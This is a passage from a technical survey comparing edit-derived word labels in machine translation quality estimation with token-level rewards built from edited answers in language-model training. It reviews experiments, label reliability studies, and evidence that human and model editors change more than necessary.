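RLMEC also trains the policy to imitate the corrected solutions, with extra weight on the revised tokens. On models with 13 billion parameters, RLMEC averaged 68.6 per cent on four question-answering tests and 44.3 per cent on four mathematical ones, compared with 64.6 and 40.9 for ordinary PPO. Removing the token-level supervision lowered scores on three of the four tests checked by about 0.6 or 0.7 points and raised the fourth by 0.2. Removing the imitation had a much larger effect, cutting accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, from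 58.2 per cent to 7.4. The model had scored 56.6 before either kind of training, so training on the token rewards alone made it much worse.

Fine-tuning on the rewriter's corrected solutions, without any token rewards, came close to the full RLMEC method in some tests. For 7-billion-parameter models, it averaged 38.12 on mathematics, compared with 38.23 for RLMEC. FIGA did badly, as it had in *TLCR*'s experiments. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's question-answering average from 58.9 to 54.9.

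### Human corrections of image descriptions

Models that describe pictures often hallucinate, meaning they mention things that are not there. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had human annotators correct the false parts of about 1,400 answers, which averaged 64 words and between two and three corrected segments. Of these methods, this is the closest to post-editing, because the image determines what the text should say, much as a source sentence does in translation.

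The training builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. Yu and colleagues multiply those in corrected segments by 5 and divide the total by the sum of the weights:

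log π(answer) = [Σ unchanged + 5 · Σ corrected] / (number unchanged + 5 × number corrected).

Each Σ is a sum of token log-probabilities. If 8 of an answer's 64 words lie in corrected segments, those words' share of the total weight rises from 12.5 per cent to about 42 per cent.

People then checked the trained model's answers to 146 test prompts. The share with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6 per cent to 21.9, the 34.8 per cent relative reduction that the paper's summary presents as its main result. The share with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7 per cent to 55.5. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions about images, without any corrections, brought that figure down to 65.1. Ordinary DPO on the human corrections brought it to 57.5, and giving corrected segments extra weight brought it to 55.5, a difference of three answers out of 146.

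### What has changed since 2024

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) still uses the basic recipe. It applies it to dialogue for treating autistic children, where a model should not go along with a child's wrong answer just to be agreeable. GPT-4.1 minimally rewrote replies that accepted a wrong answer to make them better, and edited replies that did not accept one to make them worse. An expert in autism intervention removed the pairs that broke clinical rules, about 9 per cent of the total. None of the earlier papers on methods built on AI edits describes such a check.

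TD-DPO finds the shared text by repeatedly taking the longest run of characters or tokens that both replies contain. It then reweights only the worse reply, counting changed tokens double and shared tokens half. With a Qwen model, 92.3 per cent of test replies did not give in, compared with 86.8 per cent for ordinary DPO trained on the same pairs. That is a difference of ten replies out of 182. The gaps for two other models were larger, at 9.3 and 9.9 points. Without the instruction to edit minimally, the Qwen figure dropped to 87.9 per cent.

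Lai and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller changes in the text that the replies share. Ordinary DPO had made the model repetitive and long-winded, and its replies averaged 17.8 tokens, compared with 7.8 for TD-DPO. The weights may also explain some of the improvement. In ordinary DPO, the upward push on a shared word in the better reply roughly cancels the downward push on it in the worse one. TD-DPO halves the downward push, which leaves a net upward push that also trains the model to keep producing the shared text. Some of TD-DPO's benefit may therefore come from imitation, as most of RLMEC's did.

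Other researchers have used edits without token labels. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people highlight passages they disliked and give reasons, and the model then rewrote its answer. The original and the rewrite formed an ordinary preference pair. In human evaluations, the model trained on these pairs scored 1612 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, compared with 1465 for a model trained on the same number of ordinary comparisons. Adding a separate pair for each intermediate rewrite raised the score to 1634, but the gain was not statistically significant. Ordinary DPO sometimes failed completely because the edits were small and the paired answers were so similar, so they had to use a variant designed for such pairs. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) works with edits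 by ordinary users and also treats each edited answer as a whole.

A larger group of recent methods gets token-level rewards without any editing. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model on ordinary preference pairs so that its output at each token predicts the final score. The change in the predicted score when a token is added shows what that token contributed. When an answer listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the predicted score dropped sharply at the wrong number. In reinforcement learning, the approach saved memory and time, but the resulting language model was no better than one trained in the usual way. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, divides the score of a finished answer among its tokens using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. *LLMdoctor*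 (2026) decides how important each token is by comparing the probabilities that two variants of a model give it, and uses people's preference for the whole answer to decide whether the token's reward is positive or negative.

These methods avoid the work of editing and the influence of editors' habits. But no one marks the errors, so the methods have to infer which tokens mattered from judgments of whole answers.

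### Do the gains come from the labels or from the edited pairs?

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) raises the question of whether token-level rewards in general help because they locate the error or because they amount to a better score for the whole answer. Five of the experiments above allow a partial answer, because the researchers also trained on the edited data without the token-level signal.

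| Experiment and measure | Without edited data | Edited data, no token-level signal | Edited data, token-level signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TLCR*: MT-Bench score | 4.68 | 4.21 | 5.04 |
| Xu and colleagues: win rate | 46.5 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| RLMEC, 13 billion parameters: accuracy on ECQA, a question-answering test | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Yu and colleagues: answers with a hallucination, % (lower is better) | 65.1 | 57.5 | 55.5 |
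| Lai and colleagues, Qwen: replies that did not give in, % | 58.2 | 86.8 | 92.3 |

In four of the five rows, most of the improvement comes from the edited data. An edited pair is useful by itself because the two texts are alike in topic, style and most of their wording, and the model could usually produce the better one. The token-level signal adds little in three of those rows and a moderate amount in the other, from Lai and colleagues.

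*TLCR* is the exception. It found that edited pairs with a single reward per answer did worse than ordinary human preferences, whereas Xu and colleagues found that they did better. The two teams used different conversations, editors and judges, and Xu and colleagues used Claude as both editor and judge. Any of these differences could matter, but neither paper tests them. A reward model trained to tell an answer from its light revision may learn to recognise GPT-4's style, which is little help in ranking the policy's own answers. That would explain the low score in *TLCR*, but a similar problem should have lowered Xu and colleagues' score too.

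These models are all small by current standards, and only *TLCR* and Xu and colleagues report repeated runs or error margins. The comparisons support training on edited answers more strongly than rewarding individual tokens. They also barely test the accuracy of the token labels, because a model can improve on average even if many of its token rewards are wrong.

### The same steps in WMT

The procedures match closely up to the point where someone uses the labels:

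| Step | WMT word-level task | Rewards from edits |
|---|---|---|
| Text to label | A machine translation | A model's answer, usually a rejected or faulty one |
| Editor | Crowd workers or professional translators | Usually a stronger language model; people in RLHF-V |
| What the editor can consult | The source sentence | The prompt, and often a better answer or the correct solution |
| Finding the changes | Fewest edits, with block moves switched off | Usually the Levenshtein distance |
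| Unit | Word | Token, often only part of a word |
| Removed or replaced word | BAD | Negative reward, or extra weight in the worse answer |
| Kept word | OK | Usually neutral, or a reduced weight |
| Added word | BAD tag on a gap or neighbouring word, in the years that marked omissions | Positive reward or extra weight on the new token |
| Model trained on the labels | A tagger for new translations | A reward model, or the policy itself |
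| Usual test | Agreement with labels on unseen translations | Quality of the trained model's answers |

WMT's tags and the reward methods differ in how they treat kept and added words. An OK tag marks a kept word as acceptable, so an error that the editor overlooked becomes a false OK. A neutral reward doesn't mark the word as acceptable, so the same oversight only leaves the error unpunished. For added words, WMT can mark where something is missing but not what belongs there, while most of the reward methods teach the model the missing words.

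### What both procedures assume

Whether the result is a coloured word or a reward, the labels are only as good as these assumptions:

- **The edited version is better than the original.** Xu and colleagues state this outright. *Beyond Imitation* offers some support, since its reward model gave the revisions an average score of 1.78 and the originals −1.07.
- **Every change repairs a fault.** Preferential edits break this assumption.
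- **The editor found all the faults.** Anything the editor missed gets the same label as a correct word.
- **The editor changed no more than necessary.** Rewriting a whole clause to fix one word labels the entire clause.
- **The fault lies in the words that changed.** If an answer contradicts itself, the editor can often repair either statement, and the labels follow that choice.
- **The shortest set of edits identifies the right words.** Ties and moved phrases can both break this link.
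- **Another competent editor would have changed much the same words.** A single edited version can't show whether this is true.
- **Changes of the same kind matter equally.** A BAD tag carries no severity, and RLHF-V's factor of 5 applies to every correction. TLCR's rewards do vary in size, but with how predictable the edit is.

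## Does a changed word mean a wrong word?

Researchers can directly test the assumptions that every change repairs a fault and that the editor found all the faults. To do this, they ask people to mark the errors in sentences that already have edit-derived tags, without showing them the edits. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*, using the English–German and English–Chinese parts of MLQE-PE, the dataset of rated and post-edited translations.

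### The same sentences, marked by hand

Eleven translators, six for German and five for Chinese, annotated a dataset called HJQE (Human Judgement on Quality Estimation). All had degrees in translation. They saw only the source and the machine output, and marked any words, phrases or whole clauses that distorted the meaning or broke the grammar. Two of them worked on each sentence. If their marks conflicted, the sentence went to another two, and so on until a pair agreed. A further translator then checked 400 sentences and found more than 98 per cent of the annotation accurate.

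The translators marked far fewer words than the editors had changed. In the German training sentences, the edits had produced 31,621 BAD tags on 112,342 words, or 28.15 per cent. The translators marked 10,804 words, or 9.62 per cent. For Chinese, the edits had produced 65,204 BAD tags on 120,015 words (54.33 per cent), and the translators marked 19,952 words (16.62 per cent).

Yang and colleagues don't report how many words were both tagged BAD and marked as errors by the translators, but the totals limit the overlap. Even if every word the translators marked also had a BAD tag, only 10,804 of the 31,621 German BAD tags (34 per cent) and 31 per cent of the Chinese ones would be on errors. The shares are lower if the editor kept any of the marked words. The translators therefore accepted about two-thirds or more of the words tagged BAD. The tags may still be much better than chance, since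 random tagging would have put only 9.6 per cent of the German tags and 16.6 per cent of the Chinese ones on errors.

The same assumption gives the highest possible MCC between the two sets of labels. If a share *p* of the words are errors, a share *q* have BAD tags, and every error has one, then

MCC = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))].

This comes to 0.52 for German and 0.41 for Chinese. When Kanojia and colleagues applied WMT's rule to the same post-edits a second time, the figure was 0.963. The program is consistent, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from treating a changed word as a wrong one.

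### Synonyms, moved phrases and fragments

Yang and colleagues name two causes. The first is polishing, in which editors swap a word for a synonym or move part of a sentence, and the affected words are labelled BAD. In one example, the Chinese output means "I am very happy to be asked to speak here". The editor moved "I am very happy" to the end and replaced the words for "asked" and "speak". The words for "I", "very", "happy", "asked" and "speak" were all labelled BAD, although the translators accepted all of them.

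The second cause is fragmentation, which affects serious errors. In another source sentence, a Cossack leader was "impaled on hooks", but in the output he was bumped on a hook. The translators marked the whole clause, but the editor had replaced only the verb and the noun, so the small words around them were still tagged OK.

Fragmentation leaves some words tagged OK that a translator would mark BAD, so it can't explain why the edits produced so many more BAD tags. It also seems to matter more in Chinese than in German. Yang and colleagues published the number of separate BAD stretches in each of 1,000 validation sentences per language, and dividing the number of BAD words by the number of stretches gives the average length. In Chinese, the average is 2.9 words for the edit-derived tags and 3.4 for the translators' marks, as fragmentation would predict. In German, the translators' marks are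 slightly shorter than the tags, averaging 1.7 words compared with 2.0.

The translators marked no errors in 468 of the 1,000 German sentences and 499 of the Chinese ones. When the labels came from the editors' changes, only 78 German and 5 Chinese sentences had no BAD word.

### How much of the gap is a matter of definition?

Part of the gap arises because the translators were told to ignore "minor mismatches such as synonyms and punctuation". A synonym swap therefore counts as a false BAD by definition, but it isn't always clear which words are synonyms. In the example above, the output's word for "asked" often suggests a demand, while the editor's word means "invited", so the editor could fairly call the change a correction. Punctuation also adds to the gap. In two of the published examples, the output has a Western comma where the editor typed a Chinese one. Exact matching marks the output's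 comma as BAD, though the translators were told to ignore such differences.

Requiring two translators to agree may have lowered the count further, because two people can more easily agree that a sentence needs no marks than agree on exactly where an error begins and ends.

A second comparison, which gave annotators a different instruction, found a smaller gap. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, had three annotators rate translations from MLQE-PE and highlight the errors that explained any rating below perfect. A word counted as an error if most of them highlighted it. For Estonian–English, 26 per cent of the words had BAD tags from the edits, and 18 per cent counted as errors. For Romanian–English, the figures were 22 and 13 per cent. By the same reasoning as before, at most 69 per cent of the Estonian BAD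 tags and 59 per cent of the Romanian ones could be on errors, about twice the limits for German and Chinese.

One of the Romanian examples shows how badly the tags can fail on a reordered sentence. The output was "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". Most annotators highlighted "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". The editor rewrote the sentence as "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians", and every word of the output was tagged BAD. With block moves switched off, the minimum is twelve edits whether the program keeps "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing" or replaces every word, so a different tie-breaking rule would have left those three words OK.

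The two comparisons differ in their editors and languages as well as their instructions. In *MLQE-PE*, Fomicheva and colleagues report that professional translators post-edited the Estonian and Romanian sentences, while paid editors from the online community of Unbabel, a translation company, edited the German and Chinese ones. The Unbabel editors may have changed more than they needed to. Nobody has separated the effects of the instructions, editors and languages. The limit of about a third therefore applies to one dataset under a narrow definition of error, not to edit-derived tags in general.

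### Edits that the translation did not need

Both comparisons match two kinds of label without examining the edits themselves. Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, judged each edit separately. They gave 33 translation students a short BBC text that three systems had translated from English into Finnish. The students were told to post-edit lightly, using as much of the output as possible and changing the sentence structure only where the meaning was wrong or unclear. The researchers then decided whether each change was correct, and whether the meaning or grammar had required it.

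Even under those instructions, 35 per cent of the edits to the neural system's output were correct but unnecessary. The share depended on the type of edit:

| Edit to the neural output | Number of edits | Correct but unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Word moved | 123 | 59% |
| Word deleted | 290 | 38% |
| Different word | 404 | 35% |
| Different form of the same word | 493 | 32% |
| Word inserted | 357 | 26% |
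| All edits | 1,667 | 35% |

Moved words were the least reliable sign of an error, partly because Finnish word order is fairly free. But few words were moved, and most of the unnecessary edits were ordinary substitutions, deletions and changes of ending. Switching block moves on, or tagging them better, would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

Correct but unnecessary edits made up 26 per cent for the older statistical system and 61 per cent for the rule-based one. The design of the experiment probably inflated the second figure. Finnish has a singular "you" and a plural "you" that is also the polite form. The rule-based system always used the plural, while the statistical system always used the singular. Each student edited a text that combined output from all three systems, and many students made the forms consistent. The researchers classed those changes as unnecessary,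 although an editor preparing the text for publication would have had to make them.

Koponen and Salmi (2017) report in *Post-editing quality* that an earlier doctoral thesis by de Almeida found fewer preferential edits, between 16 and 25 per cent depending on the language pair. Their own study counted 271 unnecessary edits out of 679, but it was a pilot for the larger study and used five of the same students, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

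Giving editors more freedom can raise the share of false BAD tags. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied professional post-edits of translations from English into Sinhala. The instructions allowed stylistic changes but did not require them. In a sample of 200 edited literary passages, 49.5 per cent had only stylistic changes, so every BAD tag in those passages would reflect the editor's taste. GPT-5.2, a language model, classified the passages, and three native speakers checked its work on 100 of them. News translations from the same project mostly needed mechanical fixes such as spelling and punctuation. Two datasets made under the same instructions can therefore have quite different rates of false BAD tags, depending on the kind of text.

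All these studies examine whether an edit was needed, which is slightly different from whether each changed word was wrong. Correcting one word can force changes to other words that were fine before, and a BAD tag on one of those other words is false even though the edit was necessary.

### Errors behind OK tags

An OK tag can be wrong because the editor missed an error or chose not to fix it. In the Finnish experiment, Koponen and colleagues found that 2.2 to 3.3 per cent of unedited words still needed correction, depending on the system. By that measure, OK tags are far more reliable than BAD ones.

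However, the percentage is low partly because so many of the words were good. A fairer measure is the share of needed corrections that were missed. The students attempted 1,044 necessary edits to the neural output and missed 49, or about 4 per cent. For the rule-based output they attempted 708 and missed 80, or about 10 per cent. In de Almeida's thesis, editors missed 11 to 15 per cent of essential changes. Some of the Finnish cases were not strictly false OKs, because the student had created the error. For instance, a student might change "you" to the singular in one place but leave a plural form elsewhere that had been correct before the change.

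Asking editors to change less reduces false BADs, but it may increase false OKs. In Koponen and Salmi's pilot with five students, the one who changed the fewest words, 89, had the highest share of correct and necessary edits, at 64 per cent, but also accounted for more than half of the corrections the group missed. The student who changed the most words, 169, made the most edits that were both unnecessary and incorrect. Five people are too few to establish a rule, but the trade-off is plausible because an instruction to make minimal edits encourages editors to leave doubtful wording alone, and the program then tags it OK.

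Direct annotation also misses errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares the error spans from WMT's ESA annotation with those marked by a team of highly skilled translators. The team's marks covered 90 per cent of the errors in WMT's data, but WMT's marks covered only 21 per cent of the team's. Some of the team's extra marks may be for small or debatable faults. Even so, HJQE's translators may also have missed errors. If they did, some of the BAD tags that look false were right, and the true limit is higher than a third.

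### Can a program repair the tags?

The two kinds of label differ enough that a system trained on one does poorly on the other. Yang and colleagues trained the same language model twice on the same 7,000 English–Chinese sentences, once with the edit-derived tags and once with the translators' marks. They then tested both versions against both kinds of label:

| Training labels | MCC with edit-derived tags | MCC with translators' marks |
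|---|---|---|
| Edit-derived tags | 0.468 | 0.225 |
| Translators' marks | 0.237 | 0.458 |

Each version did about twice as well on its own kind of label as on the other. The scores on the diagonal are nearly equal, so the edit-derived tags were about as easy to predict as the marks. Since random mistakes would not be predictable, the false BADs must follow patterns. Presumably, editors tend to replace the same expressions and rearrange the same structures, and a model can learn those habits as readily as real errors.

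Yang and colleagues also designed two ways to correct the tags automatically and tested them on a different kind of training data, which researchers often use because post-edits are expensive. To create this data, a system translates sentences that already have a human translation, and the program compares the system's output with that translation as if it were a post-edit. This yields tens of millions of examples, but the tags are noisier than those from real post-edits because the human translator never saw the output and had no reason to stay close to it.

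Both methods rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The first, tag refinement, replaces each BAD stretch with the matching phrase from the human translation and recalculates the sentence's perplexity. If the perplexity changes by less than 1, the method treats the two phrases as meaning much the same and changes the tag to OK. In the example about speaking, replacing one word for "speak" with the other moves the perplexity from 20.91 to 21.38, so the tag becomes OK. Swapping "asked" for "invited" changes it by 10.89, so that tag stays BAD, although the translators had accepted the word.

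The second method, tree-based annotation, discards the original tags. It divides the output into grammatical phrases, tries the replacement for each phrase, and divides the change in perplexity by the number of words. To avoid marking fragments, it tags a whole phrase BAD if the replacement lowers perplexity by more than 3 points per word, unless the phrase overlaps another with a larger drop. In the sentence about the hooks, it marks the words for "bumped on the hook" together.

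Both methods are limited because perplexity reflects fluency more than meaning. Replacing "Spanish" with "Italian" in "I don't speak Spanish" would barely change the perplexity, so tag refinement could mark the most serious error in the sentence as correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the perplexity scores are sometimes not sensitive enough and that the program matching the phrases makes mistakes.

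The corrections helped a little. The table gives the MCC with the translators' marks on the test sentences:

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Translators' marks only | 0.263 | 0.386 |
| Uncorrected tags, then marks | 0.248 | 0.391 |
| Refined tags, then marks | 0.275 | 0.404 |
| Tree-based tags, then marks | 0.277 | 0.413 |
| Uncorrected tags only | 0.095 | 0.152 |
| Refined tags only | 0.101 | 0.194 |
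| Tree-based tags only | 0.089 | 0.215 |

Adding the huge uncorrected set to the 7,000 hand-marked sentences lowered the German score and hardly changed the Chinese one. Adding the corrected sets raised both scores by 0.01 to 0.03. The hand-marked sentences alone gave much higher scores than the far larger sets of tags made by comparison with a reference, even when those tags were corrected. The experiment doesn't show how well the corrections would work on tags from real post-edits.

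Translators who had not worked on HJQE rated the predictions of two models on 100 sentences per language, from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely right). The model trained on edit-derived tags averaged 2.86 for German and 2.96 for Chinese, while the model trained on the HJQE annotators' marks averaged 3.47 and 3.81. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to their tag corrections, but the two models also learned from different labels in the final stage of training, which probably matters more. The ratings do suggest that other translators share the HJQE annotators' idea of an error.

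### Why WMT turned to direct annotation

WMT had begun to change its labels in 2022. Zerva and colleagues cite the concern that post-edits can hide where an error is and how serious it is. They also note that MQM had already proved more trustworthy in WMT's competition for evaluation metrics. That competition had produced many MQM annotations that the organisers could reuse for training, so they needed new annotations only for development and testing.

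The rusted pub, which needed only a small edit, and the accurate Chinese translation that the editor reworked anyway are part of a wider pattern. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva and colleagues) reports the correlation between quality ratings and HTER for ten language pairs. The correlation would be −1 if ratings always fell in proportion to the amount of editing. The strongest was −0.76, for Romanian–English, while English–German had −0.42, English–Chinese −0.21 and English–Japanese −0.14.

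Ratings and HTER agreed better when averaged over a whole language pair. English–German had the highest average rating and the lowest HTER, and Nepali–English had the lowest rating and the highest HTER. The amount of editing can therefore be a rough measure of a system's quality but a poor guide to the quality of a particular sentence, let alone a particular word.

The change was gradual, and in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, Blain, Zerva and colleagues (2023) again used MQM for some language pairs and post-edits for others. For a new English–Farsi test set, they used post-edits in which a translator made as few changes as possible and a second person checked the result. They also added a separate task of predicting each error's severity. In that year's English–German test data, 652 of the 1,328 errors were minor, and a binary tag does not distinguish these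 from more serious errors.

### What the tags were meant to measure

The best defence of edit-derived tags is that they were meant to estimate post-editing effort, not to identify errors. Fomicheva and colleagues describe the word labels in *MLQE-PE* as a way to estimate that effort in detail, and WMT still said in 2022 that the word-level task tested quality estimation "for post-editing purposes". If a translation agency wants to know which words its editors will change, a BAD tag on "yesterday evening" is correct, because the editor moved the phrase and the agency paid for the time. On this view, HJQE shows that effort and error are different, not that the tags are bad.

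The defence is sound for that use, but researchers have not always distinguished changed words from wrong ones. *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data* (2021) presents the task as predicting which words need post-editing, then in the next sentence calls the two labels "correct" and "incorrect". Token-level rewards depend on the labels marking wrong words, because training makes a penalised word less likely whatever the editor's reason for changing it.

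The tags are also an imperfect measure of effort. Koponen and colleagues recorded every keystroke in the Finnish experiment. The students made more edits to the rule-based output than to the neural output, but in the first two of the text's three parts, the rule-based output took less typing. They used 2.1 keystrokes per source word for the rule-based output and 3.0 for the neural output in the first part, and 2.5 and 3.2 in the second. In the last part, the rule-based output took slightly more. Many of the rule-based edits only removed a pronoun or changed an ending, but each counts as much as a word that the editor had to think about and rewrite several times.

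## What if the edit is not minimal?

Counting keystrokes and counting changed words are both ways to measure the size of an edit, but neither shows whether a smaller one would have been enough. A "minimal" edit can mean any of three things:

- the shortest difference, which is the fewest operations that turn the output into one particular edited version, and which a program can compute;
- the smallest repair, which is the fewest operations that turn the output into any acceptable version, and which depends on somebody's judgement of what is acceptable;
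- the least effort, which is whatever costs the editor the least time or typing.

Let d(y, e) be the smallest number of edits needed to turn the output y into the edited version e. The smallest repair is the lowest value of d(y, a) over every acceptable text a, and the excess is d(y, e) minus the smallest repair. In the sentence about the keys, d(y, e) is 5, but changing "in" to "on" would have been enough, so the excess is 4. The Levenshtein algorithm finds the fewest edits from y to e, but it can't detect the excess because e is the only acceptable text it is given.

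A smaller edit does not always take less effort. A translator may find it quicker to retype a tangled clause than to repair it. A language model that returns the whole edited text has to write every token again, including the ones it copies, so leaving a word alone saves it little work.

For computer programs, unlike prose, tests can show whether a correction is acceptable. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) defines a minimal correction as the smallest set of line edits that makes a faulty program pass all its tests.

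### One mistake, many changed words

Grammatical agreement can spread one word choice over several edits. Suppose an editor of the French sentence "le bord est affiché" ("the border is displayed") prefers the feminine noun "bordure". The article and the participle must change too, giving "la bordure est affichée". Three of the four original words are then tagged BAD because of one choice. Both nouns are valid translations of "border", so all three tags are wrong.

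A factual correction can require changes to other sentences. A figure in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* shows an answer that lists the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust as oxygen, silicon and iron. The editor corrects "iron" to "aluminum" and also rewrites the answer's last sentence, because it is about the uses of iron.

If punctuation marks count as tokens, the shortest difference removes seven of the last sentence's 18 words: "Iron", "rocks", "Earth's", "magnetic", "field", "core" and "composition". The "iron" in the list is also labelled BAD, which brings the total to eight, but it was the only one of the eight that was wrong. The last sentence was accurate, since iron helps to form many minerals and contributes to the Earth's magnetic field.

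The editor could not have changed much less without causing another problem. Replacing only "Iron" in the last sentence would have wrongly attributed the magnetic field to aluminum. Leaving the sentence alone would have kept it true, but the answer would have included a sentence about an element missing from its list. The size of the smallest repair therefore depends on whether an acceptable answer must be coherent as well as true.

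Labels like these can teach a model the wrong thing. FIGA would penalise any of the eight removed words to which the model had given a high probability. The reward model that Xu and colleagues train can lower its loss by giving a low reward to any of the eight. Both methods judge a token given the text before it, and by the last sentence that text already lists iron. A sentence about iron is then a sensible continuation, so the penalty discourages the model from being consistent with what it has written. A comparison would also tag the misspellings "minermal" and "ricks" as OK, because both versions in the figure contain them.

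### Equally small repairs, and causes elsewhere

Some errors have several repairs of the same size. *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) includes several people's corrections of a learner's sentence that begins "Some family may feel hurt". One person wrote "Some families" and another "Some family members". Each is a single edit, but the first makes "family" BAD, while the second leaves it OK and tags the gap after it BAD. Before WMT introduced gap tags, the second correction would not have appeared in the labels at all. A fixed tie-breaking rule can settle an alignment tie but not this disagreement, because the edited texts themselves differ. In translation, the source often shows which reading is right.

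The cause of an error can also lie in words that the editor leaves alone. For example, a poor choice of method early in a mathematical solution can lead to a false statement later without being false itself. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) looked for such points by having a model write 64 continuations from each token of a wrong solution. It calls a token critical if none of the continuations from it reaches the right answer. Critical tokens often differed from the ones that people had marked as errors.

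*Cliff Tokens* (2026) looked for the earlier point where a solution first turns towards failure. It compared restarting just before that point with restarting just before the critical token. Restarting at the earlier point produced more correct answers in 18 of 19 comparisons across models and datasets.

The results of these tests depend on which model continues the text, since a stronger model might recover from a token that ruins a weaker model's solution. They still pose a problem for RLMEC, whose editor rewrites a solution from its first mistaken step. If an earlier token led to that mistake, the labels mark the errors that followed but miss the token that caused them.

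### Asking editors to change little

People don't always make small edits when asked, as the Finnish translation students showed, and neither do language models. The prompt that Xu and colleagues gave Claude 2 asked twice for minimal changes, but in one of their examples Claude 2 still expanded a sound explanation of machine learning and added a sentence at the end. This may be partly because the prompt also asked for a "more helpful" answer. If an answer has no error, nothing determines how large the smallest repair should be.

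WMT tested automatic correction in 2025. Lavie and colleagues gave participants 6,000 translations from English into six languages, each with a quality score and marked error spans. Participants had to improve the translations with as few changes as possible. The main measure was the change in COMET, a neural model's estimate of translation quality. A second measure, the gain-to-edit ratio, divides that change by the edit rate between the old and new translations.

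Dividing the first measure by the second gives the approximate edit rate. The last column of the table shows the result for Icelandic, where COMET scores changed most, so rounding matters least.

| System | Method | Average change in COMET | Average gain-to-edit ratio | Edits per original word, Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI 1 | Retranslates, using the quality score to choose a model | +0.020 | 0.016 | 1.4 |
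| Phrase 1 | Improves fluency, reasoning in steps | +0.003 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| Baseline 2 | Corrects with the help of predicted errors | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.3 |
| Baseline 1 | Ignores the translation and starts again | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.6 |
| Pacifico | Explains the errors, then corrects them | −0.006 | −0.033 | 0.4 |
| Phrase 3 | Corrects errors only | −0.006 | −0.025 | 0.4 |
| Phrase 2 | Improves fluency | −0.010 | −0.024 | 0.5 |
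| SurreyPAI 2 | Blanks out the marked errors and fills the gaps | −0.011 | −0.007 | 1.7 |

The winning system made more edits than the original had words, so it was replacing translations rather than correcting them. Phrase 3, which was prompted to correct only errors and did not use the quality hints, lowered the estimated quality in five of the six languages. SurreyPAI 2 used the hints and came last. Its design should have limited the language model to filling in blanks for the marked words, but its edit rate suggests that the model changed other words too.

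The contest only partly tested whether systems could keep their edits small, because it ranked them on COMET alone, which favours a good retranslation over a modest repair. COMET scores are also only a model's estimates. Language models had produced most of the original translations, many of which were already good, and gains tended to be larger where the originals were weaker.

The winner would be a poor editor for producing word labels, though, because a retranslation need not preserve the old wording. The tags would mostly show where two separate translations happen to overlap. TER with an independent reference has the same weakness, and HTER was meant to avoid it.

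Code allows a more exact test, because researchers can plant a bug and know what repairs it. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. Half of the functions could be repaired by changing a single token. They calculated the excess much as above, but divided each distance by the number of tokens in the longer program.

With a plain request to fix the function, the excess averaged 0.195, or roughly 20 extra edits per 100 tokens. Adding an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess by about a third, to 0.131, and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points.

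One bug needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Difficulty doesn't explain such rewrites. Among the bug types that caused the most over-editing, models were best at repairing wrong slice boundaries (the indices that select part of a list), yet they also made the largest unnecessary changes when fixing these bugs. Over-editing isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.7 combined a high success rate with small edits.

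An annotator checked 100 working repairs with a large excess and found unnecessary edits in 82.3 per cent of the clear cases. The rest were valid alternative fixes, so a large excess doesn't always mean careless editing.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also asked models for minimal edits. Its precision score is the share of edited lines that the repair needed, with an allowance for up to two extra lines per bug. None of the nine models scored above 72 per cent. GPT-5.1-Codex repaired 76 per cent of the programs, but its precision was 40 per cent. A user who saw only the test results would miss most of the over-editing.

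Models may also edit more heavily when they didn't write the text. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) found that models made more and larger edits to another model's code than to their own. If the same is true of prose, it would add to the unnecessary edits behind most rewards made from AI edits, since the editor is usually a different model from the writer.

### Minimal and fluent corrections

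Researchers in grammar correction have long distinguished fixing a sentence from improving it. Sakaguchi and colleagues collected corrections of about 1,300 sentences written by learners of English, using two instructions. Under one, correctors were to make the fewest changes needed for the sentence to be grammatical. Under the other, they were to make whatever changes would make it read as if a native speaker had written it. Two experts and two crowd workers corrected each sentence under each instruction.

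| | Minimal edits | Fluency edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per sentence, experts | about 2 | about 4 |
| Edits per sentence, crowd workers | about 2 | about 7 |
| Identical corrections by two experts | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Identical corrections by two crowd workers | 21.8% | 5.9% |
| Edits separating two experts' versions | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Edits separating two crowd workers' versions | 2.9 | 10.0 |

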